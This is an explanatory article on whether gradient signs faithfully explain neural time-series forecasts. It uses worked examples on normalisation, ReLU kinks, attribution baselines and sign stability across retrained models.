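# Gradient-sign explanations of time-series forecasts and whether they are faithful

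## What does a gradient-sign explanation claim?

A gradient-sign explanation is a statement about which way an input moves a computer forecast. The analyst takes the derivative of the forecast with respect to each input and keeps only the sign. A plus means that the input pushes the forecast up, and a minus means that it pushes the forecast down. Weather and climate researchers in particular read neural networks this way, because a trained network has too many internal numbers for anyone to follow its arithmetic by eye. The derivative takes little computation. However, "pushes up" can mean several things, and a derivative alone supports only one of them.

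A forecasting model is a trained function f that maps an input window, the most recent time steps of one or more variables, to predicted future values. The window may include covariates, which are variables other than the forecast series that carry useful information. Some covariates, such as rainfall, are known only up to the present, while others, such as holidays and planned promotions, are known in advance. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) studies a network that takes 90 days of sales of one grocery item in one store, plus a daily promotion flag, and predicts the next 16 days of sales. Each pair of time step and variable counts as a separate input, so this window has 180 inputs.

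Other models return much more. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecaster from Amazon, gives 21 quantiles for every future time step (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025). (The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90 per cent chance of staying below, according to the model.) It can take up to 8,192 past steps and forecast up to 1,024 future steps, according to an extended paper on the model (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). One forecast of one series can therefore contain 21,504 numbers, but a gradient describes only one of them at a time.

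### From a forecast to its derivatives

The partial derivative of a forecast with respect to one input is the rate at which the forecast changes when that input alone changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates for every input, evaluated at the current window. Neural-network software computes it by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the inputs.

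A toy model with two inputs, x and z, shows the procedure. It computes u = 2x − z, then h = u², and then the forecast 3h. At x = 2 and z = 1, this gives u = 3, h = 9 and a forecast of 27. The procedure works backwards from the forecast, which changes by 3 per unit of h. Since h changes by 2u = 6 per unit of u, the forecast changes by 3 × 6 = 18 per unit of u. And since u changes by 2 per unit of x and by −1 per unit of z, the forecast's derivatives are 36 with respect to x and −18 with respect to z. The procedure computes the factor of 18 once and uses it for every input to u, however many there are.

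That sharing is why the method scales. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, a survey from 2015, one backward pass yields every derivative of a single output, whereas forward differentiation takes one pass per input. Training a network already uses backward passes to find how the error depends on the parameters. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), a study of a neural weather model, describes the small change required, which is holding the parameters fixed and carrying the derivative on to the input.

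The meaning of the signs is easiest to check on a linear forecaster. Suppose a model predicts a region's electricity demand tomorrow, in gigawatts, as 2 + 0.7x − 0.3z, where x is today's demand and z is today's temperature in degrees Celsius. With x = 6 and z = 4, the forecast is 5.0. Raising x to 7 increases the forecast to 5.7. With x back at 6, raising z to 5 lowers it to 4.7. The derivatives are 0.7 and −0.3, so each sign matches the direction in which the forecast moves when that input rises. This would hold on any other day and for a change of any size, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

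*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) stated this reading early on for classification models. It defines the sign of each entry in the gradient as indicating whether the prediction would increase or decrease when the corresponding feature increases "locally". That qualifier matters a great deal for a neural network, though not for the electricity model.

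### Which number to differentiate

Backpropagation starts from one number, but a forecast usually contains many, so the analyst has to choose which number to explain. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that most explanation methods need a scalar target, which may be a single output or a sum or average of several. This choice is easy to overlook, and it can reverse the sign of the gradient.

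The sign can depend on the horizon, which is how far ahead the predicted value lies. Suppose that a deeper discount today raises a shop's predicted sales for this week, with a derivative of 0.7, but lowers them for next week, with a derivative of −0.4, because customers have stocked up. An analyst would correctly report a plus for this week's forecast, a minus for next week's, and a plus for the average over both weeks, whose derivative of 0.15 hides two larger and opposite effects.

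The sign can also differ between quantiles of the same forecast. Increasing an input that widens the predicted distribution around a fixed median raises the 0.9 quantile and lowers the 0.1 quantile. If volatility is such an input, "volatility drives the forecast up" is true for the 0.9 quantile but not for the median or the 0.1 quantile.

Another option is to differentiate the forecast error, which changes what the sign means. If y is the actual value, the absolute error is |y − f|. Its derivative is the same as the forecast's when the forecast was too high, and has the opposite sign when the forecast was too low. In the electricity example, suppose actual demand was 6. Raising x moves the forecast of 5.0 closer to 6, so the derivative of the error with respect to x is −0.7. If demand had been 4, the derivative would have been +0.7, even with the same model and inputs.

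Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, used this kind of derivative on a forecast of Hurricane Ian that started from the weather of 23 September 2022. The error had a negative derivative with respect to the west-to-east wind at 18° north, south of the Caribbean islands, and a positive one at 22° north. They concluded that a jet stream slightly further south in the starting data would have improved the forecast. That is a sensible use of the sign, but the negative derivative does not mean that the wind pushes the forecast down. Their error also adds up many variables and grid points, and the sign may be reversed for some and not for others, so a reader can't recover the direction of the forecast from the total.

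A gradient-sign explanation also depends on whether the derivative is taken with respect to the raw input or the rescaled one. Ansari and colleagues explain that Chronos-2 first rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of its own history. A simpler model might take two values, a and then b, with mean m, and forecast m − 0.2(b − m). If m is held fixed, the derivative with respect to the centred value b − m is −0.2. But raising the raw value b by one also raises the mean by 0.5, so the forecast rises by 0.4. An explanation in terms of "the latest value" needs the derivative with respect to the raw value, which includes the effect of rescaling.

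A complete gradient-sign explanation is something like "a higher temperature reading today lowers the median forecast for tomorrow". "Temperature has a negative effect" is too incomplete to be true or false, because it doesn't specify which temperature reading or which forecast.

### Three readings of "drives the forecast up"

Even with the output fixed, the sentence "this feature drives the forecast up" has at least three meanings, and they need different evidence.

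On the narrowest reading, a gradient-sign explanation describes how the forecast responds to an infinitesimal change in an input. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) approximate f(x + ε) − f(x), for a small change ε in the inputs, as the sum over all inputs of each partial derivative times the change in that input. If a derivative is positive, a small enough increase in that input, with the other inputs held fixed, raises the forecast. This follows from the definition of a derivative and needs no experiment. There are minor exceptions. Some networks contain functions with a kink, where no derivative exists, and a derivative of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the forecast rises, falls or stays the same.

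The second reading concerns a finite perturbation, a change of a size that really occurs, such as five degrees of temperature or switching on a promotion. Readers usually want to know the effect of such a change, but the derivative's sign does not guarantee its direction. In the toy model above, the derivative of the forecast with respect to z is −18 at z = 1. Raising z from 1 to 2 lowers the forecast from 27 to 12, consistent with the negative sign. But raising z from 1 to 8 makes u equal to −4 and increases the forecast to 48, contrary to the sign.

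The third reading concerns causes in the world rather than the model. The electricity model has a derivative of 0.7 with respect to today's demand. Typing a higher figure for today into the data file raises the forecast, but it doesn't change how much electricity people use tomorrow. Kechyn makes this distinction for promotions, writing that a large score for the promotion input means that the model relies on it, "not that promotions cause sales in the world". Chen, Zhan and colleagues, whose work on El Niño is discussed below, also warn against treating their gradients as a complete causal description of the physical system.

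The usual standard for an explanation is faithfulness. In Kechyn's phrasing, a faithful explanation reflects what the model actually computes "rather than merely looking plausible". An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a programming mistake has removed the temperature column from the electricity model. "Warm weather lowers the forecast" would still sound right to any engineer, and warm weather does lower households' electricity use in winter, but the statement would be false of the model. Higgs and colleagues make the same point about expert review in the Earth sciences, where an explanation can agree with everything a scientist already believes and still misdescribe the network. Faithfulness applies to the first two readings, which are about f. The third is a claim about the world, which even a perfect account of the model would not establish.

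The natural way to find out what influences a prediction is an input intervention, which means changing one input, holding the others fixed, running the model again and comparing the forecasts. This is better than looking for patterns in past forecasts. Suppose a second electricity model computes 6 − 0.3z, where z is the temperature, and ignores today's demand, x. Demand and the forecast are both high on cold days, so they are correlated in the records even though x has no influence on the forecast. An intervention would show this, because changing x while holding z fixed leaves the forecast the same.

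In medicine or economics, such experiments are expensive, and hidden factors may distort the results. A trained forecasting model is a program, and if it uses no random numbers, its output depends only on its inputs. When one input changes and the rest stay fixed, any difference in the output must come from that change. This is a clear case of causation, even though the cause and effect are both numbers in a computer. Such interventions also connect the first two readings, because a derivative is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in input as the change in input approaches zero.

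Higgs and colleagues argue that in Earth science one generally cannot change a single feature without violating physical consistency, because temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another. An edited window may therefore be unlike anything the atmosphere produces. The intervention still correctly shows how f behaves on that input, but nobody intends to use f there. This objection matters for choosing which interventions to study, but it doesn't change what it means to influence a prediction.

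### Sensitivity and attribution

Much confusion about signs also comes from mixing up gradients and attributions. A gradient measures how the forecast would respond if an input changed, while an attribution measures how much of the forecast an input accounts for, usually relative to a baseline such as the average day. The two can have different signs for the same input.

In the electricity model, suppose the average day has demand x = 5 and temperature z = 6, which gives a forecast of 3.7. Today, x = 6 and z = 4, and the forecast is 5.0, which is 1.3 higher. Demand is one unit above average and contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the difference. Temperature is two degrees below average and contributes −0.3 × (−2) = 0.6. Temperature therefore has a negative gradient, because a warmer day would lower the forecast, and a positive attribution, because today's cold raised it. The statement "temperature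 pushed the forecast up today" describes the attribution correctly but seems to contradict the negative gradient.

Hui and colleagues give an even simpler example. For f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), the gradient is (1, −1). Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, multiplies each input's distance from a baseline by an average gradient. With a baseline of zero, it returns (1, 1). Someone who followed those two plus signs and raised both inputs by the same amount would not change the prediction.

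An attribution's sign also depends on the baseline, unlike the gradient's sign. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its derivative, and Higgs and colleagues explain that this amounts to comparing the input with one of all zeros. For today's temperature, it gives −0.3 × 4 = −1.2, since four degrees is warmer than zero. The same reading therefore contributes +0.6 relative to the average and −1.2 relative to freezing point.

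In a linear model, the two signs agree when an input is above its baseline and disagree when it is below. If the baseline is the average, a variable that is below average half the time will have conflicting signs half the time. Higgs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neural network they trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. Signed scores from the plain gradient had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.02) with signed scores from methods that weight the gradient by the input. When they ignored the signs and compared only how much each input mattered, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. These results make it less surprising that *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) reports no formal justification, to its authors' knowledge, for the long-standing practice of displaying negative gradients as negative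 contributions.

Many researchers avoid the problem by discarding the sign. This goes back at least to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which took the absolute value of each derivative to find the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. The sign matters little for locating a dog in a photograph, but it can be the most important part of explaining a forecast. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) multiplies absolute gradients by absolute inputs to explain forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects European winters. The resulting maps show which stretches of ocean the network relies on, but not whether warmer water there raises or lowers the predicted index. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) scores each input by the absolute change in the forecast after masking it,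 which also hides the direction of the effect. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), on forecasts of Singapore's economic growth, uses Integrated Gradients and cautions that its scores do not show whether an increase in a predictor has a positive or a negative effect.

Others do interpret the sign. The most careful recent example is *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which studies a network that uses twelve months of ocean and atmosphere data to predict an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Chen, Zhan and colleagues differentiated the predicted index for the peak months of 11 El Niño events and averaged the results. The derivative with respect to sea temperature was positive in the eastern tropical Pacific and negative in the northern tropical Atlantic,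 so a cooler Atlantic goes with a stronger predicted El Niño. Both signs fit mechanisms that climate scientists already accept.

In addition to checking that fit, Chen and colleagues changed the sea temperatures and winds in three ocean regions by realistic amounts and ran the network again. The index changed by close to the amount the gradients implied. Within each region, they changed many grid points together, following patterns from the observed events. The test therefore supports the gradients' combined prediction for changes of that kind, but it could have missed a wrong sign at a single grid point.

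## Does a positive gradient predict the effect of a real-sized increase?

The slope of a forecast can change as soon as the input does. Chen and colleagues' El Niño network responded to realistic changes in sea temperature and wind roughly as its gradients implied, so its slope in those directions can't have changed much over those ranges. The slopes of other models may change more. Whether a realistic change in the input has the effect that the gradient's sign predicts depends on how steep the forecast is at the starting point and how sharply it curves after that.

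Let g be the derivative of the forecast with respect to one input, h the size of the increase in that input, and M the largest absolute value of the second derivative between the old and new input values. The second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes, so after the input rises by t, the slope differs from g by at most Mt. Adding up the slope over the increase shows that the forecast changes by gh, plus or minus at most Mh²/2. The sign of g therefore correctly predicts the direction of the change whenever |g|h is larger than Mh²/2, or equivalently, whenever h is below 2|g|/M.

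Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand as 50 + 0.02(T − 18)² gigawatts, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. Demand is lowest at 18 degrees, when people need neither heating nor air conditioning. The derivative is 0.04(T − 18), and the second derivative is 0.04 everywhere. At T = 16 the gradient is −0.08, so the bound is 2 × 0.08 / 0.04 = 4 degrees. Warming by 2 degrees lowers the forecast from 50.08 to 50.00. Warming by 4 degrees returns it to 50.08, and warming by 5 degrees raises it to 50.18, even though the gradient at 16 degrees is negative. At T = 5 the gradient is −0.52 and the bound is 26 degrees, which is larger than any likely change in temperature. The sign is least reliable near 18 degrees, where the gradient is small.

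The bound is also conservative. Cooling from 16 degrees by any amount raises the forecast, because the curve gets steeper in that direction, but the formula guarantees the sign only for drops of up to 4 degrees.

A promotion flag like the one in Kechyn's sales model is a harder case because it takes only the values 0 and 1. The only realistic increase is h = 1, so the bound requires |g| > M/2. The derivative at 0 describes the effect of a tiny fraction of a promotion. No training example contains a fractional promotion, so training does little to constrain the slope there. Switching the flag on and running the model again is a better way to find the sign of the effect.

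The same goes for most single questions about a trained network, because M is usually unknown. Software can compute the second derivative at the current input, but the bound depends on its maximum over the whole step. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, recommend querying the model many times, except in special settings such as linear models and infinitesimal changes. But this takes many runs. One backward pass gives all 180 derivatives for Kechyn's window, whereas trying one step size on every input takes 180 more forecasts, and a weather model has far more inputs.

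### Flat stretches and kinks

Many networks are built from ReLUs, where ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU can make a gradient uninformative. Suppose a model forecasts a shop's sales as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is customer demand and both are in thousands of units. The forecast rises with demand until it reaches 1, the shop's entire stock, and then stays there. At x = 2, the ReLU's input is −1, so its output is 0, the forecast is 1 and the gradient is zero. Lowering x to 0 makes the ReLU's output 1 and the forecast 0. Demand therefore matters to this forecast, even though the gradient at x = 2 is correctly zero.

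This failure is called saturation, and it can also produce a misleading sign. If the model has a slight extra downward slope, so that the forecast is 1 − ReLU(1 − x) − 0.001x, the gradient at x = 2 is −0.001, which implies that lower demand raises the forecast. A fall in demand from 2 to 1.5 does raise it slightly, but a fall from 2 to 0 lowers it from 0.998 to 0.

The step-size bound doesn't help with ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear as long as each ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero, and its slope jumps when one of them crosses. The second derivative is zero between these kinks and doesn't exist at them, so M has no finite value over a step that crosses one. The forecast still changes by h times the average slope over the step. The gradient gives the correct sign up to the first kink, but beyond it the change also depends on slopes that can't be determined from the gradient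 at the starting point. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly. Two networks can therefore have the same forecast and gradient at today's temperature but respond in opposite directions to a warming of five degrees.

The linear pieces can be very small. If a layer computes 2ReLU(u) − 4ReLU(u − 0.5), its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input u goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as u goes from 0.5 to 1. Feeding this output into a second, identical layer gives two rises and two falls. Ten layers, with only 20 ReLUs in total, give 512 rises and 512 falls, each about 0.001 wide, with slopes of +1,024 and −1,024. These derivatives are all correct, but none predicts the effect of an increase of 0.01, which crosses about ten pieces.

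### Shattered gradients

That network is an artificial worst case, and training need not produce anything so jagged. Still, *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found a similar loss of structure in deep networks generally. The correlation between gradients at neighbouring points on a one-dimensional grid of inputs shrank as the networks got deeper. In a plain 50-layer network, the gradients were indistinguishable from white noise, so the gradient at one point carried no information about the gradient at the next.

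Depth reduced the correlation less in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input, and some correlation remained at 50 layers. The paper proves that in residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth, so quadrupling the depth roughly halves it. This matters for current forecasters because most use transformers, which also add each layer's output to its input. However, the 2017 study examined why deep networks are hard to train and did not test explanations of forecasts.

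In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) used a regional weather forecasting network with 21 variables. They computed the gradient of predicted rain around Paris with respect to the west-to-east wind high in the atmosphere. Adding random noise to the wind changed the prediction by only about 1 per cent, but the features on the gradient map visibly moved, in addition to any change in their strength.

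Essafouri and colleagues trace the movement to the network's components. Noise can switch on a ReLU that was off, which opens a new path for the gradient. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area and sends the whole gradient back to that location, so the gradient jumps when noise makes a neighbouring value the largest. Attention, which sets how much each position in a transformer draws on the others, can also change abruptly after a small change in the input. At a fixed grid point, a negative patch may therefore replace a positive one while the forecast hardly changes. Their remedy combines many noisy maps into one, but it takes absolute values first, which discards the sign.

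### When the sign depends on another input

A gradient's sign can also be right for a change of any size in one input and still mislead, because it can depend on the value of another input. Suppose a model forecasts a river's flow as 30 + (0.5s − 0.2)T, where T is the temperature and s is the fraction of the land under snow. The derivative with respect to T is 0.5s − 0.2, which is +0.3 under full snow cover, where warmth melts snow into the river, and −0.2 on bare ground, where warmth dries the soil. For any fixed s, the forecast is a straight line in T, so M is zero and the bound doesn't limit the step size. But a positive sign computed in March, when snow covers the land, would be wrong for July, when the ground is bare.

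The snow may also change with the temperature. At T = 5 and s = 1, the forecast is 31.5. Raising T to 10 with the snow held fixed increases the forecast to 33.0, as the positive gradient predicts. If the warming also melts all the snow, the forecast falls to 28.0. Using both derivatives predicts a fall but underestimates its size. The derivative with respect to s is 0.5T = 2.5, so the predicted change is 5 × 0.3 − 1 × 2.5 = −1.0, whereas the actual change is −3.5. The remaining −2.5 is the interaction term, which is the mixed second derivative (0.5) multiplied by the changes in T (5) and s (−1).

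A first derivative doesn't include the interaction between two inputs, and checking for interactions is laborious because Kechyn's 180 inputs form 16,110 pairs, any of which might interact. It is more practical to state the conditions along with the sign, as in "under full snow cover, a higher temperature raises the forecast", and to rerun the model for any combined change that matters.

### When software returns the wrong derivative

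All of this assumes that the software computes the true derivative, which it sometimes does not. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1. But PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at its kink, x = 0, and so returns a derivative of 0 for the whole expression there. Few inputs land exactly on a kink, although zero is a common value in rainfall data.

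A much more common problem comes from the way forecasting models rescale their inputs. If a model subtracts the average of its training data and the series later drifts to a new level, the stored average no longer fits (*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, 2026). Many models therefore use the mean and standard deviation of the current window instead, and put them back into the output at the end. The standard method is reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, by Taesung Kim and colleagues, which calculates both statistics separately for each variable and each sequence (*RevIN (ICLR 2022)*, GitHub). According to *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), almost all recent models use it. Google Research's description of a current general-purpose forecaster, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, also lists a form of RevIN.

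The simplest version uses only the mean, like the two-value model m − 0.2(b − m), whose derivative turned positive once the mean could change with the input. For a window of L values, the forecast is the mean plus Σw(x − mean), with one weight w for each input. Changing an input also changes the mean. This adds 1/L to the input's own weight w, because the model adds the mean back at the end, and subtracts Σw/L, because the model subtracts the mean from every term in the sum. The true derivative is therefore w + (1 − Σw)/L. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, derive the same coefficient and show that the coefficients for a window always add up to 1.

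Suppose an input has w = −0.01, with Σw = 0.2 and L = 50. The true derivative is −0.01 + 0.8/50 = +0.006. As a check, raising the input by 10 raises the mean by 0.2, so the forecast changes by 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.06. But if the code treats the mean as a constant, backpropagation includes only the input's own term and returns −0.01. This gradient has the wrong sign even for an infinitesimal change, the one case where a gradient should be reliable.

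Much released code does this. PyTorch's detach command keeps a number's value but stops backpropagation from passing through it. The RevIN code in optrade, a library for forecasting option prices, detaches both the mean and the standard deviation. According to its notes, the code comes from PatchTST, a well-known forecasting model, and before that from the official RevIN release. The version in Unit8's forecasting library Darts also detaches both, as does Wenjie Du's code for the PyPOTS library, which includes the comment "detach mean and stdev to avoid backpropagation".

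Detaching the mean and standard deviation is common partly because it does no harm in training. When the rescaling comes first, these statistics depend only on the data, so detaching them doesn't change the derivatives with respect to the network's weights. It doesn't change the forecasts either. The error appears only when someone differentiates with respect to the input, which the programmers may not have had in mind.

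Flow Forecast's code for iTransformer, a transformer that treats each variable as a unit, detaches the mean but not the standard deviation. In that case, if the returned derivatives for the forecast variable's own history sum to S, adding (1 − S)/L to each gives the true derivatives. On Hugging Face, the code for Timer, another general-purpose forecaster, detaches neither statistic, and nor does the core of an independent version of TimesFM 2.5, which updates its mean and standard deviation as it moves through the window. Two models with the same normalisation can therefore differ in whether their gradients can be trusted, and readers can tell only by checking the code.

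The error is worst in NLinear, a simple model that subtracts the latest value of the series instead of the mean and adds it back at the end. Flow Forecast's source code for NLinear detaches that value, so the computed gradient ignores both steps. Suppose the weights on all the earlier values add up to 0.2. Raising the latest value by 1 raises the amount added back by 1 and lowers the earlier terms by 0.2, so the true derivative is 0.8. The software instead returns the latest value's own weight, which has no effect on any forecast because it multiplies the latest value minus itself, which is always zero. That weight starts as a small random number and training never changes its sign, so the gradient sign for the latest value, often the most important input, is random.

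In models that subtract the mean, the error per input is usually smaller. In the example above, it is 0.016, so the returned derivative has the wrong sign only if it lies between −0.016 and 0. With a window of 500 values, the error would be 0.0016. However, a long window also tends to have many inputs with small weights, and even a small error can reverse the sign of their derivatives.

The standard deviation adds another term to the derivative. Toner and Darlow show that a linear model with RevIN is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that add up to 1, plus a constant b times the window's standard deviation. Raising an input increases the standard deviation if the input is above the mean and decreases it if the input is below. The added term is bz/L, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the input exceeds the mean. With b = 0.5 and L = 50, an input two standard deviations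 below the mean gets an extra −0.02, which turns the +0.006 above into −0.014. At two standard deviations above the mean, the total is +0.026. So even in this nearly linear model, the gradient at a given time step can change sign depending on the input's value. *NoRIN* (2026) replaces RevIN's linear rescaling with a nonlinear one whose settings also depend on the window, so a complete derivative has to include each input's effect on those settings.

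An analyst can quickly check for detached statistics with two sums. With RevIN, adding a constant to the whole history of the forecast variable adds the same constant to the forecast, so the true derivatives over that history must add up to 1. In the example with 50 inputs, the software's derivatives add up to 0.2. Doubling the whole history also doubles the forecast (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the products of each input and its derivative must add up to the forecast itself. This second sum can reveal a detached standard deviation that the first misses. If either check fails, the analyst can delete the detach command and compute the gradient again.

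### Inputs turned into tokens

Some forecasting models break the link between input and gradient more thoroughly by turning each value into a token, one of a limited set of symbols like the words in a language model's vocabulary. The best-known example is the original Chronos, Amazon's predecessor to Chronos-2. It first computes a scale from the mean, according to a user's question to the developers on GitHub, *Question on the scale-stationarity assumption in MeanScaleUniformBins*. It then sorts the values of the series into bins, as dtaianomaly's *Chronos* page explains. The network receives only each value's bin number, which it uses to look up a list of learned numbers.

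If the bins are 0.1 wide, the scaled values 1.12 and 1.18 become the same token, so the network processes them identically. A value of 1.21 becomes a different token with its own learned numbers. As an input rises, the network's output stays flat within each bin and may jump at the edges. The derivative through the tokens is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. In practice, backpropagation stops at the lookup because a bin number is an integer.

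The forecast may still have a nonzero derivative because of the scaling. Suppose all the values are positive, and the model divides them by their mean and later multiplies its output q by that mean. A small rise in any of the L inputs raises the mean by 1/L of that amount and leaves the tokens unchanged, so the derivative is q/L for every input. With q = 1.5 and L = 100, that is +0.015. This derivative is correct, but it would be the same if the network had learned that a high value three days ago predicts a sharp fall. What the network has learned about individual values affects its response to a change only if the change is large enough to alter a token.

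One workaround is to take the gradient with respect to the list of learned numbers that represents a bin, and use it to estimate the effect of switching to the next bin's list. This estimate gives a direction, but it relies on points between the two lists, which correspond to no token and which the network was never given in training. Moving the value up by a bin or more and running the model again avoids this problem.

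More recent models have mostly removed the difficulty. Hugging Face's *Chronos-Bolt (Tiny)* page describes a successor that groups the history into patches of several observations before feeding it to the network. TimesFM 3.0 uses patches of 32 values. Patches still contain ordinary numbers, so a small change in one of them passes through to the forecast. *Sundial* (2025), a family of general-purpose forecasters, also trains without discrete tokens. It can generate several possible futures from the same history, so measuring an input's effect on one of them requires using the same random numbers before and after the change.

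### Networks that fix the sign in advance

A designer can also rule out sign reversals by building a monotone network, in which raising a chosen input can never lower the forecast. The simplest way is to make every weight on the paths from that input to the output zero or positive, and to use only activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. By the chain rule, the derivative is a sum over those paths, where each term is a product of weights and activation slopes. None of these factors is negative, so the derivative can't be negative at any input values. The forecast therefore can't fall when the chosen input rises by any amount, or when several such inputs rise together. If an input should only lower the forecast, the designer reverses its sign first.

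The guarantee limits what the network can represent. No monotone model can reproduce the demand curve 50 + 0.02(T − 18)², which falls and then rises, or a river whose response to warmth depends on the snow. If the real relationship changes direction, some forecasts will be wrong. ReLU networks with positive weights can also only produce curves that get steeper as the input rises, so they can't represent the shop whose sales level off when stock runs out. Activation functions that flatten out solve this second problem. So does adding λx to an otherwise unrestricted network whose slope with respect to x never goes below −λ. The sum can't decrease as x rises, but the designer has to limit how steep the network can be.

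If a network is constrained so that a higher price can never raise the forecast, "a higher price lowers the forecast" is a faithful explanation of it. But the sign comes from the designer's decision and would be the same if the data pointed the other way. The constraint also allows a slope of zero, so it doesn't establish that price has any effect on the forecast.

Window normalisation can undo even this guarantee. Suppose every weight in the mean-subtracting model is positive, the weights add up to 1.5 and the window has 50 values. An input with a weight of 0.002 then has a true derivative of 0.002 − 0.5/50 = −0.008, so raising it lowers the forecast even though the network is monotone in the normalised values it receives. In this model, keeping the sum of the weights at or below 1 restores the guarantee.

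## How stable is the sign across similar inputs and similar models?

A gradient sign describes one model at one input. It may change if the input differs slightly or if engineers retrain the model from a different random seed, but readers usually assume it won't. For example, someone who learns that a higher temperature lowers tomorrow's forecast will expect the same to be true if the temperature had been a tenth of a degree higher.

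### Near-identical inputs

The best-known demonstration comes from image recognition. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a barely visible amount. The network kept the same label with about the same confidence, but of the 1,000 pixels with the largest gradients before the change, fewer than 300 on average were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Integrated Gradients did no better against this random noise. Changes of the same size designed to disrupt the explanation altered it far more than the noise did.

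They used absolute gradients, so their experiment shows which pixels seemed to matter but not whether any sign flipped. However, the cause they identify also affects signs. When the inputs change slightly, each partial derivative changes by roughly the sum, over all inputs, of a second derivative times that input's change. Suppose a window has 180 inputs, like Kechyn's, each second derivative in the sum has size 0.1, and every input moves by 0.01. If all the terms have the same sign, the derivative changes by 180 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.18, enough to reverse a derivative of 0.1. If the moves are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical change is only about 0.013. Deliberately chosen changes therefore flip signs more easily than random noise does, and signs are easier to flip in windows with many inputs.

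In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared nine explanation methods on networks that classify time series such as sensor recordings. They added small disturbances to each series and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The plain gradient was among the less robust methods. Their measure combines changes in sign and size, so it doesn't give a rate of sign reversal either. The closest case among forecasting models is Essafouri and colleagues' rain network, whose gradient map changed under noise that hardly affected the forecast.

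### Unstable but faithful

The gradient correctly measured the network's sensitivity at each exact input, with and without the noise. The two maps differ because the network's slopes differ at those inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude from this difference that the gradient is a bad method.

Suppose a model computes 0.7x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its derivative, 0.7 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9.3 to 10.7 and is negative at about 48 per cent of inputs. Moving x by about 0.003 can change the slope from its maximum to its minimum. Each sign correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, so each is faithful in the narrowest sense. But raising x by 1 always raises the forecast by between 0.68 and 0.72. An unstable sign is therefore a good reason not to use the gradient to predict the effect of larger steps, but it doesn't mean that effect is uncertain, since running the model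 again would measure it.

Stability shouldn't be rewarded for its own sake either, because an explanation that gave every input the same score would be perfectly stable and useless. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a variant of Integrated Gradients that can approach this case. It follows the path from baseline to input and divides each change in the output among the pixels, using weights based on squared gradients. One setting controls how even the weights are, and at its extreme every pixel gets an equal share. At the setting they chose, the method was about 55 times more stable than the next-best method across six image networks, but only 0.44 per cent better on tests of fidelity to the model. Myana and colleagues warn that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Squaring the gradients also discards their signs,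 so the scores can't show which pixels raise the output and which lower it.

### Equally accurate models

Retraining is a harsher test than input noise, because it changes the function. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 networks on each of several tabular datasets, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They drew 24 networks per dataset and compared the gradients of all 276 pairs at the same test points. In a second experiment, the networks differed by one training example instead of by seed.

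The table gives the average rank correlation between two networks' gradients, which is 1 if both networks put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For comparison, the last column gives the correlation between gradients at different test points in one network.

| Data | Different seeds | One training example changed | Different points, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
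| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The Seizure data are the most relevant here because their inputs are successive readings of brain activity. Two networks' gradients for the same recording were hardly more alike than one network's gradients for two different recordings. Gradients from networks trained with different seeds were even less correlated for German Credit, which has only 800 examples. For one loan applicant in that dataset, Black and colleagues plot features whose gradients have opposite signs in different networks, so the same feature counts towards the prediction in one network and against it in another. They don't report how often this happens. A forecasting team could find out for its own model by retraining it with 20 seeds and counting how often each input's gradient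 is positive.

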